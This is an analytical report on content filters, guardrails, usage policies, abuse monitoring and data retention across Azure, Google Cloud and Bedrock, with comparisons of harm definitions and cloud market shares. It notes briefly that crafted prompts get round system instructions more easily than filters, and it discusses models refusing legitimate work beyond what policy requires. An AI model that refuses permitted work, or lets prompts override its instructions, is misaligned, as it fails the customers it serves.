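Google illustrates this with a prompt that tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In one run, the answer scored 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, both of which Google counts as medium. The filter would block this answer at a threshold of low or medium but allow it at high. Google defines harassment as abuse that targets "another individual". The universe is not an individual, so Google's classifier, at least, does not stick closely to its written definition.

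From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, these filters are off unless the customer turns them on. The change may have come earlier, because *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025), a post by two Google product managers, described the filters as off by default before that model came out. However, Google's instructions for sending requests directly still give the default threshold as medium and above.

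Google also restricts a setting called BLOCK_NONE, which returns the scores without blocking anything. Anyone may choose the off setting, which returns no scores, so a customer may find it easier to turn the filter off than to use it only for scores.

Customers cannot turn off some filters. *Safety and content filters* lists these as the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data. Google Cloud's overview of safety tools instead lists child sexual abuse material and long quotations from copyrighted work. The overview also states that the adjustable filters check only answers, so customers who want to screen prompts need another tool, such as Google's paid Model Armor service.

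Google does not change the adjustable filter for a model it has already released. The crime-fiction company could test its product on one version of Gemini and know that the filter would be the same the next month. A newer model might have a stricter filter.

Even with the filters off, Google's rules can still apply through refusals trained into Gemini, and Google says its advanced models are designed to give safe answers without filters. These refusals have no threshold to adjust, but customers can still steer the model with standing instructions. Ahmed and Iyer suggest, for example, that a company define nudity according to its own culture and list the exceptions it allows. They recommend using the filters as well, partly because clever prompts can get round instructions more easily than filters.

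### Bedrock Guardrails, a filter the customer builds

A guardrail on Bedrock is a set of rules that the customer creates, tests and attaches to its requests. Besides content filters, AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists rules that block chosen topics and words, mask personal information, and check whether an answer follows from its source. The customer writes some of these rules in its own words. A bank, for example, could describe illegal investment advice and have the guardrail block it.

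AWS writes the definitions for its content filters. Its *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines violence as glorifying or threatening to inflict physical pain or injury. The museum's factual history falls outside that definition. So does a stabbing that the novelist doesn't glorify, although the filter might flag the scene if one brother threatened the other first.

Customers set the strength of each Bedrock filter to none, low, medium or high. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a low-strength filter blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while a high-strength filter also blocks content classified as harmful with low confidence. "High" therefore blocks the most content on Bedrock but the least on Azure.

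Confidence is also a poor substitute for severity. A customer may want to allow mild threats and block severe ones, but the classifier can be highly confident that a mild threat is a threat. Lowering the filter's strength lets through the cases the classifier is less sure about, which aren't necessarily the mild ones. The customer can also set a filter to detect content without blocking it, which Azure customers need approval to do.

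Guardrails come in two tiers, Classic and Standard. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, Classic supports English, French and Spanish. Standard supports many more languages and also looks for harmful content hidden in code, such as in comments. It allows up to 1,000 characters to define a banned topic, compared with 200 in Classic. Customers choose the tier, and AWS suggests that some may stay with Classic while they test the newer one.

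A company's central administrators can impose a guardrail on all its accounts. AWS first offered this as a preview and made it generally available in April (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If several guardrails apply to a request, the strictest control applies (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026). An engineer at a large bank could therefore face a filter, set by the bank itself, that nobody on the team can remove.

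Some models on Bedrock do not work with an attached guardrail. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in the edition for AWS's European cloud, lists OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 among them. A request to either model fails if the customer attaches a guardrail, so a customer who wants AWS's filter must send the text for checking separately. AWS is probably not trying to impose its definitions of harm through this tool, since it made the tool optional and left out two models from a prominent developer.

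A request without a guardrail still meets the model's trained refusals, and AWS can still monitor the customer's traffic for abuse.

### What customers do with the defaults

Microsoft, Google and AWS don't report in their filter documentation how many customers change the defaults. Posts on Microsoft's forum show that some do, but people post there because something has gone wrong, so the posts don't show what other customers do. Azure's medium threshold may apply to nearly every application built on the models it covers, or mainly to those whose builders never had a reason to change it.

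If Kreimer is right that people tend to keep the settings they are given, the effect now differs by platform. A company that keeps the defaults on Azure gets a filter set at what Microsoft defines as medium severity, while one that keeps them on Google Cloud or AWS has no adjustable filter in place. The tendency to keep defaults therefore can't by itself show that platforms restrict their customers, because its effect depends on which default each platform chose.

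Google's move to "off" is hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms keep tightening their control. Azure's approval rule fits that idea much better, because customers cannot loosen the filters beyond the high threshold without Microsoft's consent. This matters a great deal to the museum and perhaps to the psychiatrists, but hardly at all to most companies, since few products need to handle content that Microsoft rates as high severity.

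The museum may be able to avoid Azure's filter and still use OpenAI's models. Bedrock also offers GPT 5.5, and the museum would have no guardrail there unless it built one. It would still have to do the work of moving and accept whatever the model itself refused to discuss.

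## Contracts, monitoring and suspension

Bedrock customers must follow several written policies even if they never set up a guardrail. If the crime-fiction company chooses Claude as its model, it has to follow AWS's acceptable use policy, AWS's responsible AI policy and Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's policy, which is 17 pages long, is the most likely to cause the company trouble.

### Three rulebooks for one chatbot

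AWS (2021) wrote its acceptable use policy for everything it sells, and last updated it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The policy bans fraud, child sexual exploitation, violating other people's rights, and promoting violence or terrorism. Few readers would take the ban on promoting violence to cover a stabbing in a detective novel.

AWS's responsible AI policy requires customers that use AI for riskier purposes, such as decisions about someone's health, job or loan, to assess the risks and arrange "appropriate human oversight". They must also explain how they use the service if AWS asks. Under the August 2025 version of its service terms, AWS can request copies of a customer's client-side applications, meaning the software that runs on users' own devices.

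Model developers' rules reach customers as pass-through terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* collects the terms for other companies' models. AI21 Labs, for instance, sells its own models on Bedrock, and anyone who uses one agrees to its terms. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, customers now get automatic access to the models in their region, but Anthropic still requires them to submit a first-time usage form before using Claude.

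Contract terms can also bind the customers of the company that builds the application. Hyland, a software company, passes on both AWS's service terms and the model developers' terms to its customers through its *Additional AI Terms* (2026). An employee of one of those customers may have to follow one of Anthropic's rules even if they don't know about Bedrock.

Customers must follow both the platform's rules and the model developer's, so the strictest rule on any point applies, and it is often the developer's. AWS forbids customers from using its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control, while Anthropic forbids any use of Claude to design weapons or develop targeting software. A defence contractor whose system requires an officer's approval before it fires might therefore comply with AWS's policy and still break Anthropic's.

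Novelists are more likely to violate the rule on sex than the one on violence. Anthropic bans depictions of sexual intercourse and lists no exception for fiction. A sex scene between a detective and a suspect could therefore violate the policy even if a stabbing in the same novel doesn't.

### What Anthropic changed in November 2026

Anthropic published the current version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. One of them concerns who must follow the policy. The previous version covered people with "passthrough access" to Claude, while the new one expressly names cloud customers and their end users.

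*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, warns that even a clarification can matter, because a builder's customers or its own lawyers can now quote the text against the builder. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording and finds several changes that go beyond clarification.

| | From September 2025 | From 12 November 2026 |
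|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic may act against a customer | When it learns of a violation | When it suspects one |
| What it may do | Throttle, suspend or terminate access | The same, or warn the customer or limit access |
| Personalised targeting of voters | Banned | No general ban |
| High-risk uses | Seven broad categories | Eleven named areas, plus six kinds of physical action by machines |
| Automatically generated content for publication | High-risk, so it needs human review and a notice that AI was involved | Not on the high-risk list |

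The change in the first row affects every customer, because Anthropic can now suspend a company on weaker evidence than before. Anthropic also states in the new policy that a block by its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation, so a blocked scene does not necessarily count against the crime-fiction company. Customers in certain fields can apply for adjusted safeguards, but the two programmes Anthropic names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, not fiction.

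Anthropic loosened its rules on elections. A company that sells campaign software can now have Claude write a different letter to each voter, using what the campaign knows about them. It still may not send voters mass automated messages that hide that they are AI-generated, contain made-up endorsements, or mislead people about how to vote. The change applied to customers on every cloud at once, and AWS did not have to change its own policies.

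Anthropic mostly made its rules on high-risk uses more precise. If a company uses Claude to rank job applicants, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before anyone acts on it. The company must also tell applicants that AI was involved, but it doesn't have to name Claude. A chatbot may explain how a law works without such a review, but not advise a tenant on her dispute with her landlord. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full where the law allows it, but a person must review any refusal or reduced payment.

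These high-risk duties have probably changed for companies that sell to other businesses, although Cornelißen reports Anthropic's position that they have not. In *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the previous version, Anthropic said the duties applied to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. The new policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. A firm that sells applicant-ranking software to employers might reasonably have thought itself exempt before, but would have trouble arguing that now.

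The crime-fiction company must tell users, at the start of each chat or somewhere else in the product, that they are talking to an AI. If it gives its chatbot tools, such as a browser, it is also responsible for whatever the chatbot does with them.

### How AWS looks for violations

AWS describes its abuse monitoring in enough detail to reconstruct the steps, as they stood in October 2026:

1. Automated classifiers look for activity that violates AWS's terms or those of a model's developer.
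2. For some models, AWS keeps customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days. With most OpenAI models, it keeps only what the classifiers flag. With Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps everything.
3. Software searches the stored text for signs of abuse. For the two Fable models, AWS employees may also read it.
4. If AWS finds a potential violation, it may email the customer to ask about its use of Bedrock.
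5. AWS may suspend the customer for breaking the rules or for not replying.

In the first step, AWS takes on the job of enforcing other companies' policies. The crime-fiction company could therefore get an email from AWS about an Anthropic rule that has no equivalent in AWS's own documents.

Most text on Bedrock may never reach the third step. AWS does not retain prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8, for example, whatever setting the customer chooses. For the Fable models, AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how much its employees may read. The page on abuse detection limits human review to traffic that classifiers have flagged, but the page on data retention allows it "on any request".

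Customers can easily miss the fourth step because AWS sends its questions to the email address on their account. AWS advises customers to monitor that address, but at a small company it may belong to a developer who has left. AWS does not specify how long a customer has to answer.

### Who reads the prompts sent to Fable

Anthropic attaches extra conditions to Fable, one of its most capable public model families. AWS (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 is a "Covered Model", a category with additional rules on data retention, safety review and access. These rules apply wherever customers get the model.

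When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June 2026, customers still had to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, and AWS warned that this data would leave its "data and security boundary". Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and planned to require the same retention for future models of similar ability.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the reason for keeping so much text is that a classifier that checks single messages can miss some attacks. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and a spying campaign may be spread over many requests that look innocent one by one. This is a reasonable argument for storing traffic, but it doesn't settle which company should store it.

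InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that prompts for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed within AWS, and that this guarantee had got Bedrock through many companies' legal and security reviews. One commenter had a contract with AWS that covered health data, but none with Anthropic. A German commenter called the data-sharing requirement a deal breaker. In Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the security researcher Chris Farris complained that Bedrock was no longer a neutral broker between customers and model developers. Farris and InfoQ both attributed the requirement to Anthropic rather than AWS.

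AWS withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch, at Anthropic's request, because of an unrelated US export control directive. The two companies had changed the arrangement by the time Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September. AWS announced that it would keep the text itself for up to 30 days, that Amazon employees would do the human review, and that customers would not have to share anything with Anthropic. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an account of trying Fable 5.1 the day after its release, confirms that customers had to switch on the new AWS review setting before using the model.

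By October, AWS was applying the same arrangement to Fable 5. AWS kept the old sharing setting so existing customers would not have to change anything, but the setting no longer caused AWS to share their text.

Some customers can avoid the review. Under a joint AWS and Anthropic programme, eligible companies may use the Fable models without data retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep the stored text in their own accounts, under their own encryption keys, with automated checks and no human readers. Customers have to ask Anthropic for the exception, even if their concern is that Amazon's employees could read their prompts.

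Anthropic therefore still required that somebody be able to read the traffic, but AWS took over that role. AWS did not explain the change in its September announcement. Complaints from hospitals and European companies may have prompted it, and AWS also had its own reason to want customers' data back inside its boundary.

Who reviews flagged content also depends on the cloud platform. Anthropic says that retained text stays within Google Cloud when customers use the covered models there. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates the service and reviews flagged content. Foundry customers that normally have zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use these models. Someone who wants to use Fable but doesn't want Anthropic to read the prompts would do better on Bedrock than on Foundry, even though Anthropic's usage policy is the same on both.

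### Legitimate work that a model refuses

In its guide to blocked content, AWS first refers police analysts and crisis services to the model developer's policy when a model refuses their work. AWS says some restrictions are absolute, but the developer may grant exceptions to others through an approval process.

The second step is to test several models on data that resembles the real work. AWS suggests checking how often each model completes the task, which kinds of content it refuses, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. It also recommends repeating the tests from time to time, since developers change their policies and training.

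AWS puts the police and the crisis service in the same group, but Anthropic's policy affects them differently. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. An analyst who asks Claude which of 50 threatening letters deserves an investigation is probably asking for something the policy forbids, and better prompts won't change that. The police force would need another developer's model or a special contract with Anthropic, which may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers.

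The crisis service has a better case, because Anthropic exempts internal summaries from its high-risk duties as long as they are not themselves the medical advice or decision. If Claude refuses to summarise a counsellor's notes, the refusal is probably stricter than Anthropic's policy requires, so it makes sense to test other models and reword the instructions.

The guide does not suggest asking AWS to overrule a refusal. AWS could hardly do so, because the developer trained the refusal into the model. But AWS can offer models from many developers under one contract, so a customer who dislikes one developer's rules can often try another's without leaving the platform. This makes it harder to argue that AWS imposes a single standard on everyone.

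### Google and Microsoft

Google has an acceptable use policy for Google Cloud and a prohibited use policy for generative AI. According to Google Cloud (2025), monitoring starts with automated classifiers, as it does at AWS. If they detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 30 days, in the region the customer has chosen. Authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts and contact the customer for clarification. Google may suspend customers who fail to fix the problem or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

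This is lighter than AWS's treatment of Fable, because Google stores prompts only after something looks suspicious. Customers can also request an exception through a form, and if Google approves it, Google stores none of their prompts for this purpose.

Microsoft sets out its rules in a code of conduct for its AI services. Like Google, Microsoft may have employees read suspect traffic, though AI models review a sample of it first. Microsoft also vets customers who ask to switch off a content filter before it lets them do so. It gave the startups it turned down the reason "Unmanaged", which refers to the type of customer and not to whether their use was acceptable.

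### Notice, reasons and appeals

Customers can get reasonable notice before a rule changes. Anthropic gave them five weeks' notice in 2026, and it offers email alerts about usage policy changes through its *Trust & Compliance Center*. AWS reserves the right to change its acceptable use policy by posting a new version on its website, and it treats continued use of its services as agreement.

Notice before a suspension is much less certain. AWS may email a customer, Google may ask for clarification, and Anthropic may send a warning, but their enforcement pages don't commit them to it. In its service terms, AWS does promise to notify customers about prohibited content, which means content that breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or materially violates the customer's agreement. Sinnet, which operates AWS's Beijing region, makes the same promise. The customer then generally has two business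 days to remove the content before AWS or Sinnet takes it down or suspends the service. This procedure is less useful for a chatbot than for a website, because a chatbot's offending answer may be gone before anybody complains.

AWS's page on abuse detection, Google's equivalent and Anthropic's usage policy contain no promise to give suspended customers reasons, no description of an appeal process and no figures on how many customers each company has suspended. AWS refers people with questions to their account team or to customer support. The companies may offer more elsewhere, and the law may require them to.

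Anthropic writes most of the specific content rules for Claude on Bedrock. AWS adds some broad prohibitions and does most of the enforcement, which gives it real power over how vague words such as "glorify" are interpreted. A cloud platform that trained the model itself both writes the rules and enforces them. The monitoring that Google describes covers only its own language models, and for those Google writes the usage policy, trains the models to refuse, reads the flagged prompts and decides whom to suspend.

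## Comparing policies: have the definitions of harm converged?

Researchers have compared the written policies several times since 2024, and they mostly find that companies use the same broad categories of harm but differ on what each one covers. If every supplier banned the same things, the crime-fiction company would gain nothing by switching, and it would hardly matter whether AWS or Anthropic had written the rule.

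### What developers banned in 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 model developers and listed the 127 uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic banned 69 of these uses, OpenAI 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six.

The most common specific bans were on misinformation and harassment, each found in the policies of 26 of the 30 developers. Only 21 mentioned harm to children, but the other nine did not allow it, since all 30 banned illegal content in general. Seven mentioned weapons, and four mentioned content that promotes eating disorders. Nine startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

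For each pair of developers, Klyman then calculated the share of the 127 items that both banned or neither banned. Anthropic matched Amazon, Cohere, Meta and three other developers on Bedrock on less than 60 per cent of the items. Klyman concluded that AWS would need to enforce several substantially different policies.

This measure makes short policies look alike. Together, a company that hosts models, banned seven items. If it had shared no bans with the Technology Innovation Institute, the two would still have matched on 114 of the 127 items, or 90 per cent, because both left out nearly everything. But policy length doesn't explain all of Anthropic's difference from the others. If Anthropic had banned everything that Cohere banned, the two would have matched on 82 per cent of items. Since they matched on less than 60 per cent, at least 14 of Cohere's 46 bans were missing from Anthropic's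 longer list. Anthropic may have worded some of those bans differently, because Klyman counted two bans as the same only if the wording was nearly identical.

Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, dealt with differences in wording by sorting bans into a hierarchy of categories. They read eight government documents from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine developers, and found 314 specific risks in 45 broader categories. Every developer banned harassment, but none named more than six of the 11 specific kinds in that category, which included bullying, trolling and publishing someone's private details. Nearly all banned celebrating suffering, but Cohere's rule was about belittling victims, Mistral's covered Holocaust denial, and DeepSeek and Baidu banned whitewashing wars of aggression.

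Zeng and colleagues left out Microsoft and Amazon because their policies were too general to add anything, so AWS and Azure are very unlikely to have spread detailed definitions through those policies. Their detailed definitions are in their filters, which may differ even on whether the museum visitor's question about Treblinka counts as violence.

### Newer comparisons

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* sorts the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI under 15 headings. Only four headings had rules from all five companies: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the service itself. Even on child safety, definitions differ. Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a child, wherever they live, while DeepSeek refers to 18 or the local minimum age. The comparison started from Anthropic's terms and checked the others against them, so it may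 understate how much the others cover.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates free expression, examined eight developers' rules on hate speech and disinformation. All except xAI had rules on both, but none clearly explained what harm the rules were meant to prevent. EU DisinfoLab's *Terms of (dis)service* (2025) finds that the terms of 11 chatbots rarely define misinformation, even where they mention it.

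These counts vary depending on who does them. The Future of Free Speech credited DeepSeek with a rule against disinformation and a rough definition of it, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* lists no such rule. This is probably because the think tank counted any ban on misleading people, although DeepSeek could also have changed its terms between the two reviews.

The think tank also gave each developer's model the same 64 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sport. Some prompts asked for the arguments on one side, and others for a Facebook post. Grok 4 answered all of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 91 per cent, GPT-5 80 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 73 per cent. In a smaller test in February 2024, Google's model had answered 46 per cent and Anthropic's 36 per cent. Both companies banned hateful content, so a shared policy heading is a poor guide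 to what a model will refuse, or whether it will refuse the same things a year later. The testers submitted each prompt only once and only in English, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Three definitions of hate

The Future of Free Speech quotes enough of the policies to compare three suppliers' rules on hate as they stood in mid-2025.

| | Mistral | Anthropic | Google |
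|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier bans | Promoting hate or discrimination | Inciting or promoting hateful behaviour, and promoting discrimination | Hatred and hate speech |
| Whom the rule protects | People with any of eight listed traits, such as race, religion or caste | People with any of several listed traits "or any other identifying trait" | Not stated |
| Exceptions | None stated | None stated | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons |

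Suppose a novelist wants a page in which a murderer rants about how much he despises old people. Mistral's list of eight traits doesn't include age, so Mistral seems to allow the rant, but its terms of service contain a second list that ends in "etc.", which might include age. Under Anthropic's rule, age is surely an identifying trait, so whether the rant is allowed depends on whether a villain's rant promotes discrimination. Google might make an exception for art, but the novelist can't know that in advance.

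Rules on sexual images differ just as much. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image filter, cites both Runway's and Google's rules from 2024. Runway banned any depiction of adult nudity, while Google banned explicit material meant for pornography or sexual gratification. Google's rules would probably have allowed nude figures for a life-drawing class, which Runway's prohibited.

### How a list of harms spreads

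Companies without their own set of harm categories can borrow one. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, runs its guardrails on Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, so Microsoft's categories also apply to UiPath's customers. Databricks, a data company, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its product documentation. The image filter categories in *SafeVision* refer to the rules of six companies, including Adobe, Google and OpenAI.

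*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a safety benchmark built on the 314 risks that Zeng and colleagues extracted from policies. A developer that trains a model to do well on it is partly training the model to follow other companies' policies.

For years, the most widely borrowed definition came from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scored comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one "likely to make people leave a discussion". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times used it.

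Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to remove toxic text from training data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. Using Perspective for both could hide its mistakes. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. If Perspective removed such sentences from a model's training data, the model would seldom produce them, and Perspective would then give it a good score.

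Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without telling users which version they were getting, so anyone who relied on its definition of toxicity also got its changes to that definition. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. It explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that it won't help users migrate. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, one user had no other toxicity tool and found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate as a replacement. Another suggested a newer Gemini model. Some Discourse customers had already switched to a feature that uses a language model to screen posts and can be adapted to each community. Hartmann and colleagues saved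 Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers could still check old results.

The replacements for Jigsaw's Perspective API may make definitions of harm diverge, or they may replace Jigsaw's definition with another supplier's. OpenAI offers a free classifier with 13 fixed categories and, like Jigsaw, can change the model without changing its name. Vettly's advertisement *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* offers former Perspective users the same categories through an "OpenAI provider". Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it will preserve something close to the old definition. Whoever writes the instructions for Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight classifier, can supply the definition, so many companies could use it while defining harm differently.

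MLCommons, a non-profit whose AI risk group includes companies, academics and civil society, maintains a list of hazards as part of its AILuminate benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues admire how the list is run, partly because MLCommons numbers the versions and no single company controls it. Developers that want a good score have a reason to adopt its categories, but MLCommons can't make a cloud platform block anything.

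### China's official list

In China, the state defines the categories of harm. Official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that generative AI services must guard against, from gender discrimination to subverting state power. Chinese cloud companies sell services that help customers comply with the official requirements.

Chinese developers have largely copied the state's categories into their own terms. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90 per cent of the risk categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI, and were the only two developers in the sample to ban disrupting social order. DeepSeek's terms for its own service had detailed bans in nearly all of 17 categories of harmful content, but the licence for its open-weight model had them in only 5. The state's list evidently had more effect on the service terms than on the licence.

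A Chinese model can still apply Chinese restrictions when a foreign platform hosts it. The Future of Free Speech tested Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen through Google's cloud platform. Llama answered 95 per cent of the prompts and Qwen 53 per cent. When asked only to set out arguments, Qwen refused solely on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. Google probably did not cause those refusals, since it served both models.

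Platforms still have to interpret an official list. Klyman quotes a ban on "damaging the honor and interests of the state" that appears in both Baidu's and DeepSeek's terms. The two companies must decide what that covers, much as AWS must decide what "glorify" means, though under stricter government oversight.

### Why the headings look alike

Companies might have similar rules because they copied a dominant supplier, because they face the same laws and public pressure, or because they agree about what is harmful.

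Copying is easy to prove when texts are nearly identical. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence. Databricks' policy matched those of two research coalitions, BigScience and BigCode, on more than 90 per cent of items. But these texts came from Meta and researchers, not the big cloud platforms. Anthropic's policy was the most detailed but among the least like the rest, so other developers did not simply copy it.

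The law clearly explains the similarity in China, where the official rules came first and companies repeated their wording. It explains less elsewhere. More than 40 of Klyman's 127 items concern content that may be illegal, but Zeng and colleagues found that companies' policies covered more risks than the governments' documents did. Law may also affect what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on disclosure and found that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did slightly better, partly because they published more about their usage policies. However, the more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

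Laws might influence a model's answers even if no company writes a rule. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that some leading models are significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. One possible reason is that people living under such regimes publish less criticism for models to learn from.

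Lawful content is the best test of whether companies agree about harm, because no statute forces them to ban it, and they often disagree. In Klyman's sample, DeepSeek and Together broadly banned some types of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. Some rules also seem to follow business interests more than a settled view of harm. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Experts also disagree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent blames toxic content mainly on users who provoke the model, while another comment attributes it to developers' choices of training data and filters.

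Companies surely agree that child sexual abuse is harmful, but they would ban it anyway because of the law. Bans on misinformation are harder to explain. No ban was more common in Klyman's sample, even though much misinformation is legal. Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to their own assessment of harm. That is plausible, but a developer that sincerely believed misinformation was dangerous would have written the same rule. Published policies don't show which motive led to the rule, but internal drafts or a record of who had complained before each change might.

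## Market figures on cloud and model supply

Suppliers define harm differently enough that the crime-fiction company might benefit from switching. How easily it can switch depends on how many suppliers there are and what they sell. The most often quoted market figures measure spending on cloud infrastructure, which is only a rough guide to which companies handle AI requests.

### Cloud spending

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS took 26 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 per cent each. These estimates, like the others in this table, come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm.

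| Quarter | AWS | Microsoft | Google | The three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2021 | 33% | 21% | 10% | 64% |
| Q3 2024 | 31% | 20% | 13% | 64% |
| Q4 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

Since 2021, Google has gained nearly as much as AWS has lost, and the total has barely moved.

The changes are small enough that the way revenue is classified matters. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) says the firm reclassified some of Azure's revenue as software, which lowered Microsoft's share compared with earlier figures. A year later, the firm's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share for the third quarter of 2024 at 62 per cent, two points below the sum of the original shares. Estimates also differ between firms. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia gave Microsoft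 22 per cent and Google 11, according to Computer Weekly, while Synergy gave them 20 and 13.

Two sources give a higher combined figure of 67 per cent. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* applies it to the whole market, but Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) applies it only to public cloud. Public cloud excludes hosted private cloud, where a provider runs machines for a single customer.

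These shares measure spending on rented computing, storage and the development tools built on them, not the number of AI requests or applications. A bank that stores decades of records may spend far more than a chatbot company with a million users. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, but that total includes databases and everything else Google Cloud sells, so it can't show how many prompts Google handled.

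Some of the money also comes from model developers. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). That spending will raise AWS's share regardless of how many customers build chatbots on Bedrock.

Synergy now counts Anthropic as a cloud provider, with 2 per cent of the $168 billion market, or about $3.4 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the previous quarter, so that figure evidently excludes most of its sales. Some of those may be counted in AWS's or Google's share instead.

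### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so AWS contributes 676 points with its 26 per cent share, while a company with 2 per cent contributes 4.

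In the fourth quarter of 2025, the three cloud platforms contributed:

28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421

With the shares for the third quarter of 2026, they contribute:

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

The smaller companies add little to the score. Alibaba and Oracle add 16 points each, SpaceX adds 9 with its 3 per cent share, and three companies with 2 per cent add 4 each. A dozen more have around 1 per cent each, and the rest have less. The whole market scores about 1,360, roughly the score of a market split equally among seven companies.

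The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The worldwide cloud infrastructure market is well below that, and its concentration has fallen. At the end of 2021, the three platforms alone contributed 1,630 points. Their combined share has since dropped by only three percentage points, but they have become more equal in size, which lowers the index.

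This result depends heavily on what counts as the market. A company might rent models only from AWS, Microsoft or Google, perhaps because its security team has approved no one else. If the three divided such customers' business in the same proportions as they divide cloud spending, their shares would be about 43, 31 and 26 per cent, and the index would be nearly 3,500. Nobody has shown that AI requests divide that way, but a customer like this could have very little choice even though the worldwide score is low.

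### Why a national market can be tighter

Worldwide figures include suppliers that many customers would never consider. A British publisher, for example, is unlikely to be choosing between AWS and China Telecom. Alibaba and the six other Chinese companies on Synergy's list hold about 10 per cent of the market. Without those seven, the three American platforms have 68 per cent of what remains and contribute about 1,600 points.

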